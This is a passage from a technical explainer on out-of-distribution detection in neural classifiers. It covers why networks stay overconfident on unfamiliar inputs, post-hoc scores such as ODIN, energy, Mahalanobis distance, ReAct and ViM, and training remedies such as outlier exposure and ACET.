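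In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a related tendency under covariate shift. As they rotated images of the digit 6 or added noise to pictures of cars, the average prediction moved towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is each class's share of the training labels, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10.

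The pattern held fairly consistently across eight datasets, including sketches of ImageNet objects, photographs of skin lesions from another country and product reviews by new users. Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the images and a transformer on the text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

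Their explanation resembles the filtering idea. The weights in later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that matter for training images. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie less along these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the constants alone gave predictions close to each class's share of the training data.

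When a network's predictions drift toward the class shares in its training data, its confidence is low only if the classes are balanced. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, a network that fully reverted to those shares would label any scan it could not interpret "healthy" with 95% confidence.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial examples for an MNIST classifier produced stronger features than the original digits and pushed predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, did the same in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the predictions towards the constant, as expected.

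This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited length, while the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest how one network could show both behaviours. Their analysis of idealised, infinitely wide networks suggests that with very many input dimensions, a ReLU network's response hardly varies among inputs of modest size, even though most of those inputs are unlike the training data. The growth would appear only at larger sizes.

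The drift is also far from complete, since networks can still be highly confident on random noise, as described in the previous section. It is an average tendency across eight datasets, so it does not guarantee low confidence on any particular kind of input.

### What keeps confidence high within the pixel range

Pearce and colleagues investigated why confidence fails on ordinary unfamiliar images. They trained networks on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. A score based on softmax probabilities reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. Fitting a probability distribution to the features of the training images, and scoring each new image by how probable its features were, raised the AUROC to 92.6%.

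They attribute the 4.2 points gained to inputs whose features differ from those of the training images but still lie where the softmax gives high confidence, as with the aeroplane in the first section. Part of this gain also comes from training images that are ambiguous between two classes, which rightly get low confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, meaning that an unfamiliar image and a training image produce practically the same features. No calculation on the features can then tell the two apart, because the network has already discarded the difference.

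The 7.4 points are an upper estimate of overlap, since any error in the fitted distribution counts towards it. Still, the result goes against the common view that boundaries extending into empty space are the main problem. In networks pre-trained on ImageNet, both causes nearly vanished and the feature-based score was close to perfect. But the datasets in that test included satellite images, pets and bean leaves, which are probably easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none of these tests used noise.

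In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) recorded the average activation of each feature in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same across features for ImageNet photographs but varied widely for OOD photographs, with some features far more active than the rest. Gaussian noise produced a pattern similar to that of the OOD photographs.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these spikes caused the overconfidence by capping every activation at the 90th percentile of activations on ImageNet photographs. The cap lowered the FPR95 of a detector based on softmax confidence from 67% to 58%, averaged over four sets of OOD photographs. The spikes therefore explain some of the high confidence, but most of the errors remained after capping.

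Spikes are compatible with the finding that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker features, because a few very active features may not make up for many inactive ones in the feature vector's total length. The balance between these two effects probably varies with the network and the input, which may be one reason confidence on noise differed so much between the experiments in the previous section.

### Normalisation layers and transformers

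Most modern networks contain layers that rescale activations to a standard range, and the two main kinds affect extrapolation differently. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit's activation and divides by a standard deviation. In use, both numbers are fixed estimates from the training data, so an input ten times larger still produces a much larger result. Batch normalisation may therefore not prevent the effect in the ReLU theorem, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. It may also contribute to overconfidence closer to the data. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes partly to the mismatch between the stored statistics and those of OOD inputs.

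Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, computing both separately for each input. Activations of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do activations of 100, 200 and 300. Scaling up the input therefore stops making a difference. Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence can approach 1 along a ray only if the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot approach 1 along the ray.

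Ziomek and colleagues showed that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps the network's average output bounded for every training set. Without normalisation, there is always some training set for which the average output grows without limit. Their proof assumes squared-error loss, which is more common for predicting numbers than for classification.

Small networks of ordinary width behaved as the theory predicts. Without layer normalisation, their outputs continued the trend at the edge of the data, while with it the outputs soon levelled off. In one test, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger proteins. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, against 31% for the network without it, although all the networks did about equally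 well on small proteins.

However, layer normalisation does not seem to cause the drift towards a constant. Kang and colleagues trained matching networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, and found similar trends in all three. Rocha and colleagues, by contrast, list normalisation among the reasons some networks converge instead of diverging.

The ReLU theorem does not cover a typical transformer, for two reasons. Transformers generally use layer normalisation or a close variant, RMSNorm, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes of large language models and vision models. Their attention layers also multiply activations by one another, so these layers are not piecewise linear. Rocha and colleagues point out that every transformer block still includes a small fully connected network, which they expect to extrapolate as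 poorly as any other. However, they claim unlimited growth only for networks that have no normalisation and predict unbounded numbers.

Even if layer normalisation kept the gap between two logits from exceeding 10, confidence could still reach 99.995%. Normalised networks can also change their output abruptly. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks with batch normalisation and ReLU in which an exponentially small change to the input can change the prediction. These networks are worst cases built by hand, but trained transformers have no general protection against confident errors either. The vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues fooled with nearly black images uses layer normalisation, and those images were all well within the valid pixel range.

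## How can a trained classifier be used to flag unfamiliar inputs?

Most detectors, called post-hoc methods, leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from numbers it already produces. They suit large networks, which are expensive to retrain, and they do not change the classifier's labels for inputs the detector accepts.

Softmax confidence is the oldest of these scores. It depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall size, and the logits themselves discard much of what the features contain. Most later methods try to recover some of this lost information:

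| Method | Year | Uses | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2016 | logits | the largest class probability |
| ODIN | 2017 | logits | the same at a high temperature, after a small change to the image |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2018 | features | distance to the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread |
| Energy | 2020 | logits | the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits |
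| ReAct | 2021 | features | any logit score, after capping large activations |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 2022 | features | distance to the k-th closest training example |
| ViM | 2022 | both | energy, set against the part of the features that is unusual in training |
| LogitGap | 2025 | logits | the average gap between the top logit and the others |
| Catalyst | 2026 | activations | another score, multiplied by the total activation |
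| DAVIS | 2026 | activations | another score, computed from features that include spread or peaks |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 2026 | both | how much the input would add to the diversity of the likeliest classes |

### ODIN: a high temperature and a small change to the image

Liang and colleagues kept the softmax but added two steps before reading off the confidence. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T, so that the score becomes

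S(x; T) = maxₖ e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Ordinary confidence is the case T = 1. ODIN typically uses T = 1,000.

A high temperature helps because ordinary confidence depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and the ones closest to it. Suppose a four-class network gives a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for both "car" and "truck". It gives an unfamiliar image 10 for "dog" and 6 for each of the others. Ordinary confidence is 88% for the dog and 95% for the unfamiliar image, when the dog should score higher. At T = 1,000 the dog does score higher, with 25.14% against 25.08%. This tiny difference is enough because a detector uses only the order of the scores.

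At such temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the other image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network, where a dog image had a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit and vehicle logits far below, while an unfamiliar image had one high logit and the rest close together. With only two classes there is a single gap, so changing the temperature cannot change which of two inputs scores higher.

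The second step moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Each pixel is moved slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's top score. This reverses a common adversarial attack, which moves pixels to lower the score of the correct class. If each pixel moves by ε, the logarithm of the top score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In-distribution images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar images with the same starting score, so their scores rose more. A large ε makes detection worse, probably because this approximation holds only for small steps.

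The two steps together cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs. ODIN helped much less with near OOD inputs. When Liang and colleagues trained the same architecture on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The results on random noise were better. These are FPR95s for ordinary confidence, followed by ODIN:

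| Network and training set | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% → 0.0% | 23.5% → 0.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.4% → 0.2% | 88.3% → 0.5% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers), CIFAR-100 | 99.2% → 1.0% | 98.2% → 0.1% |
| Wide ResNet (40 layers), 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | 99.7% → 10.7% | 99.7% → 48.6% |

However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each kind of OOD input, using 1,000 held-out images of that kind. The noise figures therefore show how well ODIN works when the user already has samples of the noise. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but later experiments contradicted this.

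Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned ODIN on adversarial examples instead of samples of the test inputs. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, this raised ODIN's FPR95 from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than the 79.7% for ordinary confidence. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, tuned ε on samples of the test inputs, but on their own CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN still accepted 89% of Gaussian noise, compared with 68% for ordinary confidence.

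### Why rescaling cannot catch inputs far along a ray

The ReLU theorem of Hein and colleagues limits any detector of this type. As explained in the previous section, the gaps between logits keep growing along the ray, so dividing the logits by a constant only makes the overconfidence appear farther out.

ODIN's very high temperature does not postpone the failure by much, because the threshold has to be lowered along with the scores. For example, the least confident photograph that a ten-class network accepts might have a top logit 10 above each of the others. At T = 1,000 its score is 10.09%, barely above the minimum of 10%, and the threshold has to be set at that score. An input on the ray is then accepted as soon as its top logit is more than 10 above each of the others, which happens at the same distance as it would without rescaling. A detector has to use something other than the gaps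 between logits to catch such inputs.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size of the logits:

energy score = log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The name comes from physics, where improbable states have high energy. The energy is the negative of this expression, so a high score means low energy and a familiar input. The expression is always slightly above the largest logit, and the difference shrinks when one logit dominates.

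Consider two inputs with logits (6, 1, 1) and (16, 11, 11). The gaps are 5 in both cases, so both have a confidence of 0.987. Their energy scores are 6.01 and 16.01. Liu and colleagues show exactly what the softmax removes:

log(confidence) = largest logit − energy score.

Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the cat-and-dog network of the first section, the cat and the aeroplane both get 95% confidence, but their energy scores are 4.05 and 2.05. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

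On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, energy lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of OOD photographs from 51.0% to 33.0%. That was slightly better than ODIN's 35.7%, although energy has no settings to tune. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and for textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so the gain was mostly near the threshold that FPR95 uses. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%.

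Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. They reason that training pushes up the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum, and so raises the score of training images. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, because nothing in ordinary training sets the level of the score. Adding 10 to every logit of an image raises its energy score by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

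The energy score can also fail for inputs far out along a ray. If the top logit rises with distance, the score rises without limit, so more distant inputs look more familiar. If all the logits fall but the top one falls most slowly, the score falls too, and the detector flags the input even though the classifier's confidence approaches 100%.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a more recent score called LogitGap, which is the average difference between the top logit and the others. The same quantity dominates ODIN's score at high temperatures, but LogitGap computes it directly. Like softmax, LogitGap doesn't measure the overall size of the logits, so it gives (6, 1, 1) and (16, 11, 11) the same score of 5.

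LogitGap adds a way to leave out uninformative classes. With a thousand classes, most logits belong to classes unrelated to the image and look much the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so LogitGap averages only over the highest N logits. It chooses N without real OOD images by blending the features of in-distribution images, adding noise, and picking the value that best separates the result from the originals. The reported results on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, are better than those of softmax and energy.

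LogitGap provably accepts no more OOD inputs than a softmax score whose temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998, so the theorem does not cover ordinary softmax confidence, which uses a temperature of 1.

### Distance to the class averages

A detector can also skip the logits and check whether the features resemble those of training images. Lee and colleagues do this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average in units of the usual spread. The method has four steps:

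1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their own class's average and which features vary together.
4. For a new input with features h, compute the distance to every class average and keep the smallest.

The score is the negative of the smallest squared distance:

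M(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Our cat-and-dog network has two features, one for pointed shapes and one for long muzzles. Suppose the four training cats have a first feature of 2.5 or 3.5 and a second of 1.75 or 2.25, in every combination. The four training dogs have a first feature of 1.5 or 2.5 and a second of 2.75 or 3.25, again in every combination. The averages are (3, 2) for cats and (2, 3) for dogs. In both classes, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second, and the features do not vary together. We can therefore find the squared distance to a class average by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them.

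Each training cat is one standard deviation from the cat average on both features, so its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The aeroplane, at (1, 0), is 2 below the cat average on both features. That is 4 standard deviations for pointed shapes and 8 for muzzles, so its squared distance is 16 + 64 = 80. Its squared distance to the dog average is 148, and the method uses the smaller of the two. Almost any sensible threshold would flag the aeroplane, although the classifier was as confident about it as about the cat.

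Lee and colleagues justify the method by showing that if each class's features follow a normal distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. However, a softmax classifier's features need not be normally distributed. As a check, they labelled images by the nearest class average and found that this was about as accurate as the classifier.

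The Mahalanobis score may work without using the classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class averages with a single average and covariance for the whole training set and detected OOD inputs about as well as the original method. The paper concludes that the score does not depend on how confidently the network classifies an input. Combining the score with ODIN improved results, which is consistent with the two using different information.

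The plain distance was not what made the method famous. Lee and colleagues added a small change to the pixels, as in ODIN, and a weighted sum of distances from many layers of the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD inputs, the FPR95s were:

| Method | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 45.5% |
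| with the pixel change | 7.7% |
| with many layers | 8.6% |
| with both | 3.6% |

Without the additions, the Mahalanobis distance did much worse than ODIN. The additions need tuning, and in this comparison Lee and colleagues tuned them on images from the OOD test set. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead, the method usually did almost as well. One exception was the CIFAR-100 ResNet where ODIN failed badly. There, the Mahalanobis method's FPR95 for house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

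Results on noise are mixed. Abdelzad and colleagues tested the distance computed from a single late layer, with the pixel change. On ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it caught practically all Gaussian and uniform noise. On a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, it missed 26% of the Gaussian noise and 45% of the uniform noise. On an MNIST network, it missed 27% of the Gaussian noise and 31% of the uniform noise, compared with only 2% and 4% for ordinary confidence.

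They proposed using the output of an early layer, arguing that the last layers keep what distinguishes the known classes while early layers respond to more general properties of an image. They average each channel of the early layer over the image and train a one-class support vector machine on these averages. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the training examples without needing any OOD examples. This detector had an FPR95 of 0% for both kinds of noise on all five of their networks. They did use some OOD images to choose the layer, although the best layer in a CIFAR-10 ResNet was the same for all four OOD sets they tried.

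### Distance to the nearest training examples

Class averages describe the training data poorly if a class forms several clusters or an irregular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assumptions about the shape by comparing a new input with individual training images. It divides each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction remains, and stores the results for the training set. For a new input, it computes the distance to every stored vector, sorts them and uses the k-th smallest. With z for the new vector and z₍ₖ₎ for its k-th nearest neighbour, the score is

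−‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a stray training image. In our example with k = 2, the cat at (3, 2) has a distance of 0.02 and the aeroplane 0.56.

Dividing by the length has a price, which a third input shows. Suppose an image of static sets off both features ten times as strongly as the cat does, giving (30, 20). The scores for the three inputs are:

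| Input | Features | Confidence | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 2) | 95% | 4.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Aeroplane | (1, 0) | 95% | 2.05 | 80 | 0.56 |
| Static | (30, 20) | 100% | 40.00 | 7,760 | 0.02 |

The static's feature vector points in exactly the same direction as the cat's, so both get the same nearest-neighbour score. Energy and confidence rank the static as more familiar than the cat, and only the Mahalanobis distance flags it. Features of (0.3, 0.2) would also get the nearest-neighbour score of a typical cat, even though weak features are one of the main signs of an unfamiliar image. Real networks have many more feature dimensions, so an unfamiliar input's features are less likely to point in the same direction as a training image's.

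Storing and searching the training features is also slow for large datasets. How well the method works depends on the data. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared their new method with eleven others. The nearest-neighbour score did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 27.5% compared with 37.0%. It did worse on SSB-Hard, a set of near OOD photographs for ImageNet, with 88.5% compared with 80.6%.

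### ReAct: capping large activations

ReAct caps the unusually large activations described in the previous section before the network computes its logits. It replaces each activation hᵢ with

min(hᵢ, c),

where the cap c is a percentile of activations on in-distribution images. At the 90th percentile, one in ten ordinary activations also gets cut. The logits then follow from the capped features in the usual way, and the detector can apply confidence, energy or another score to them. The cap is a compromise, as Sun and colleagues explain, because it should preserve the activations of in-distribution images while cutting the abnormal ones.

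Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found in *Catalyst* that ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 57.5% to 30.8% over four OOD sets, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Capping keeps very large activations from inflating the score, but it does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. With a cap of 3.5, the static in our example goes from (30, 20) to (3.5, 3.5). Its two logits are now equal, so its confidence drops from 100% to 50%, the lowest possible value. Its energy score drops from 40 to 4.19, still slightly above the cat's 4.05. ReAct would therefore catch the static when combined with confidence but not when combined with energy.

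### ViM: an extra logit for "none of these"

Logits indicate which known class an input resembles, but features contain information that the logits don't. *ViM* (2022) combines the two by adding one logit, the virtual logit, which is large when the features are unusual.

The method rests on the observation that training features do not vary equally in every direction. Most of their variation lies in a smaller set of directions, called the principal subspace. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, for example, and for networks of that size the usual choice is to keep the 1,000 directions with the most variation, as *In or Out?* (2023) describes. Whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside this subspace is its residual r. The steps are:

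1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the constants in the logits drop out.
2. Find the principal subspace of the training features.
3. Compute the length of the new input's residual, ‖r‖.
4. Multiply it by a constant α to get the virtual logit.
5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score, and a high value means OOD.

The constant α is the average top logit on in-distribution images divided by their average residual length, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) restates it. This ratio puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.

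Suppose the average top logit is 4. An input with logits of 4 and 1 and an average residual gets a virtual logit of 4, and the virtual class gets a probability of 49%. If the residual is half as large again, the virtual logit is 6 and the probability 88%. The aeroplane's logits were 2 and −1, so with an average residual it would also get 88%. Unusual features and weak logits therefore both raise the score. Some algebra shows why they trade off so exactly:

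ViM score = 1 / (1 + e^(energy score − α‖r‖)).

ViM ranks inputs by their energy score minus their scaled residual, so it does not improve on the energy score alone when an unfamiliar input has an ordinary residual. This is most likely for near-OOD inputs, which activate the same directions as the training images.

### What the methods of 2026 add

The softmax, energy, Mahalanobis, ReAct and ViM scores now serve mostly as baselines. Several newer methods multiply these scores, calculate them from different features, or replace the Mahalanobis distance with a measure that takes less computation.

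Catalyst adjusts an existing score using the activations inside a convolutional network. Each of the network's features is the average of a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Averaging discards how the activations were distributed. A grid with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with 4, 0, 0 and 0, but their maximums are 1 and 4. Hassan and colleagues compute the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, cap large values as in ReAct, add up the results over all grids, and multiply the existing score by the total. Unfamiliar images tend to have lower totals, so the multiplication pushes their scores further down.

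Applied to the energy score, Catalyst lowered the average FPR95 of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 35.5% to 16.6%. Adding ReAct lowered it to 13.2%, compared with 19.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The paper reports this gain as a 32.87% reduction, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 6.5 percentage points. The best combination reached 17.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 21.9% for the best earlier method. The improvement was marginal for near-OOD inputs.

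The ImageNet result also casts some doubt on the paper's explanation. The version with the best FPR95 added up the means, which are the ordinary features. Standard deviations and maximums, which capture information that averaging discards, did slightly worse at 17.5% and 17.6%. The gain on ImageNet seems to come from the total strength of the features. On CIFAR-10, however, the maximum was clearly better than the mean.

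*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses the discarded information to change the features themselves instead of multiplying a score. One version adds a multiple of each grid's standard deviation to its mean, and the other replaces the mean with the maximum. Any existing score can then use the new features. Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, benefited most. With the nearest-neighbour score, its average FPR95 fell from 69.1% with ordinary features to 37.2% with the standard deviations added, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier method tested. Using maximums lowered it only to 66.7%, so the choice of statistic matters a great deal. On a ResNet-50, *DAVIS* reduced FPR95 by about 8% relative to the best earlier method, and by 2.6% for near OOD inputs.

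Pasarkar and Dieng's own method, the Vendi Novelty Score, measures how much a new input would add to the diversity of the training data. To calculate the diversity of a set, they square the cosine of the angle between every pair of feature vectors, including each vector paired with itself, then average the squares and take the reciprocal. Two items with identical features have a diversity of 1, and two with perpendicular features have a diversity of 2, so the number works like a count of distinct items.

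An input's novelty to a class is how much the logarithm of the class's diversity increases when the input is added to it. The detector adds up these novelties over the few most probable classes, giving more weight to classes with higher softmax probability. It can also subtract the input's novelty to the whole training set, which sometimes helps.

To make this fast, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class's features. The simplified formula depends on the input only through the squared cosine of the angle between its features and that direction. The score used in practice therefore roughly measures how well the input's features line up with those of the classes to which the network assigns high probability. Like the nearest-neighbour score, it ignores the length of the feature vector.

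The simplification did not hurt accuracy in their tests. On ImageNet, averaged over a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, the Vendi Novelty Score had an FPR95 of 39.0%, compared with 45.1% for the runner-up and 59.6% for softmax confidence. The runner-up, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, builds on a 2025 proposal to give all feature vectors the same length before fitting the distributions. It took 65 milliseconds per image on the ResNet-50, compared with 0.8 for the Vendi Novelty Score. The new score did as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them.

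On CIFAR-10 the Vendi Novelty Score had a much smaller lead, at 26.9% against 27.5% for nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100 another method had a slightly better FPR95. SSB-Hard remained difficult, and the Vendi Novelty Score accepted 76% of its images as familiar.

### The ranking depends on the network and the settings

Several recent methods beat all others on one type of network and fail on another. SCALE, from 2023, multiplies an input's features by a factor computed from their own activations. In the *Catalyst* comparison, it was the best earlier method for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Hassan and colleagues found that on Swin-B, a transformer, it accepted 98% of OOD images, which is worse than flagging images at random. On the same network, the energy score accepted 78% and plain softmax confidence accepted 61%. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest that SCALE fails because it relies on in-distribution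 images having higher average activations than OOD ones, which need not hold in transformers.

Even the same architecture and training set can give opposite rankings. Two of the 2026 papers tested SCALE and ASH, a 2022 method that prunes activations, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their average FPR95s were:

| Method | *Catalyst* | Pasarkar and Dieng |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.3% | 37.0% |
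| ASH | 21.0% | 81.6% |
| SCALE | 21.1% | 71.8% |

The two papers used partly different OOD sets, but both included textures, house numbers and scenes. Much of the gap probably comes from the individual trained networks and how each paper chose its settings. Many papers report improvements of a few points over an earlier method, which are small compared with differences of this size.

How a detector's settings are chosen also affects what a result on noise means. Pasarkar and Dieng had no OOD photographs to tune on, so they followed a common procedure and used generated images of Gaussian noise to choose the settings of the Vendi Novelty Score and most of its competitors. They acknowledge that such images may not resemble the inputs a detector receives in use. A detector tuned this way ought to catch Gaussian noise, so catching it would be weak evidence that the detector can flag unfamiliar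 inputs in general.

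## Can a network be trained to be unsure about what it has not seen?

Ordinary training never penalises confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so one remedy is to add such a penalty. This requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, but nobody can collect in advance the ones a classifier will receive in use. Researchers therefore train on stand-ins, such as photographs from other sources or noise, and hope that the network will also be less confident on other unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks instead try to measure, without stand-ins, how much uncertainty remains after learning from the training data.

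### Photographs as stand-ins

The best-known version comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Each training step uses labelled photographs and a batch of unlabelled outliers, and the loss has two parts:

−log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

Here x is a photograph with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the second part (0.5 for images). The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K for the outlier.

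In the cat-and-dog classifier, a photograph of a cat that gets 95% for "cat" adds only 0.05 to the loss. If an aeroplane among the outliers also gets 95% for "cat", the bracket is 1.52. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if both labels got 50%. Training therefore pushes the network to learn what separates aeroplanes from cats.

The paper took ordinarily trained networks and trained them a little longer with outliers. The CIFAR networks saw small pictures from the web, with the CIFAR photographs removed. The other two saw photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, minus the thousand in ImageNet-1K. These are the AUROCs of softmax confidence before and after, where the last column uses the most similar OOD set in each test:

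| Training set | Average over eight OOD sets | Gaussian noise | Rademacher noise | Most similar OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | 94.7% → 99.6% | 79.9% → 99.8% | CIFAR-100: 87.9% → 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | 64.7% → 95.7% | 79.4% → 93.0% | CIFAR-10: 75.4% → 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% → 92.2% | 33.7% → 76.5% | 62.0% → 65.1% | other ImageNet classes: 72.8% → 97.9% |
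| Places365 | 66.5% → 90.6% | 72.2% → 93.5% | 47.7% → 90.2% | other types of scene: 61.5% → 63.1% |

None of the training outliers were noise, but most networks still got much better at detecting it. Results were uneven on near-OOD inputs. The network trained on Tiny ImageNet improved a lot, probably partly because its outliers came from the same collection as the OOD test images. Two of the other three networks hardly improved on the OOD set most similar to their training data.

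The outliers used in training have to be varied. When they were all noise-distorted images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A network trained on CIFAR-100 with only CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers hardly improved either. The number of outliers mattered less, since 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection.

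The method had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's test error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, and a network trained with outliers from the start had a lower error of 4.26%.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, a drawback that this test could not reveal. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, then tested them on the same classes in photographs from two other collections and in CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most OOD sets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits.

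They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs, some of which resemble shifted versions of the known classes. A network trained to give low confidence to every unusual picture may also fail to recognize a dog in an unusual picture.

Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which conflicts with the earlier result. Both experiments included networks trained with outliers from the start, so the different outlier collections are a likely reason for the conflict. If so, a different choice of outliers could avoid the damage in some cases. But low error on ordinary test images doesn't resolve the objection about fog and blur, because a network can stay accurate on those images while becoming less accurate on foggy or blurred ones.

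### Noise as a stand-in, and the worst case near it

At about the same time, Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that use noise as the outliers, so nobody has to guess which photographs will be representative. In the simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of every training batch is the smoothed noise described in the second section. The loss penalises the highest class probability on each noise image.

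Their other method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), adds a search before each update. It changes the pixels of every noise image by up to 0.3, over 40 small steps, to find a nearby image on which the network is as confident as possible. It then penalises the confidence on that image. The images it finds change as the network learns.

These are the mean confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The optimised noise in the test came from a stronger search of 200 steps:

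| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
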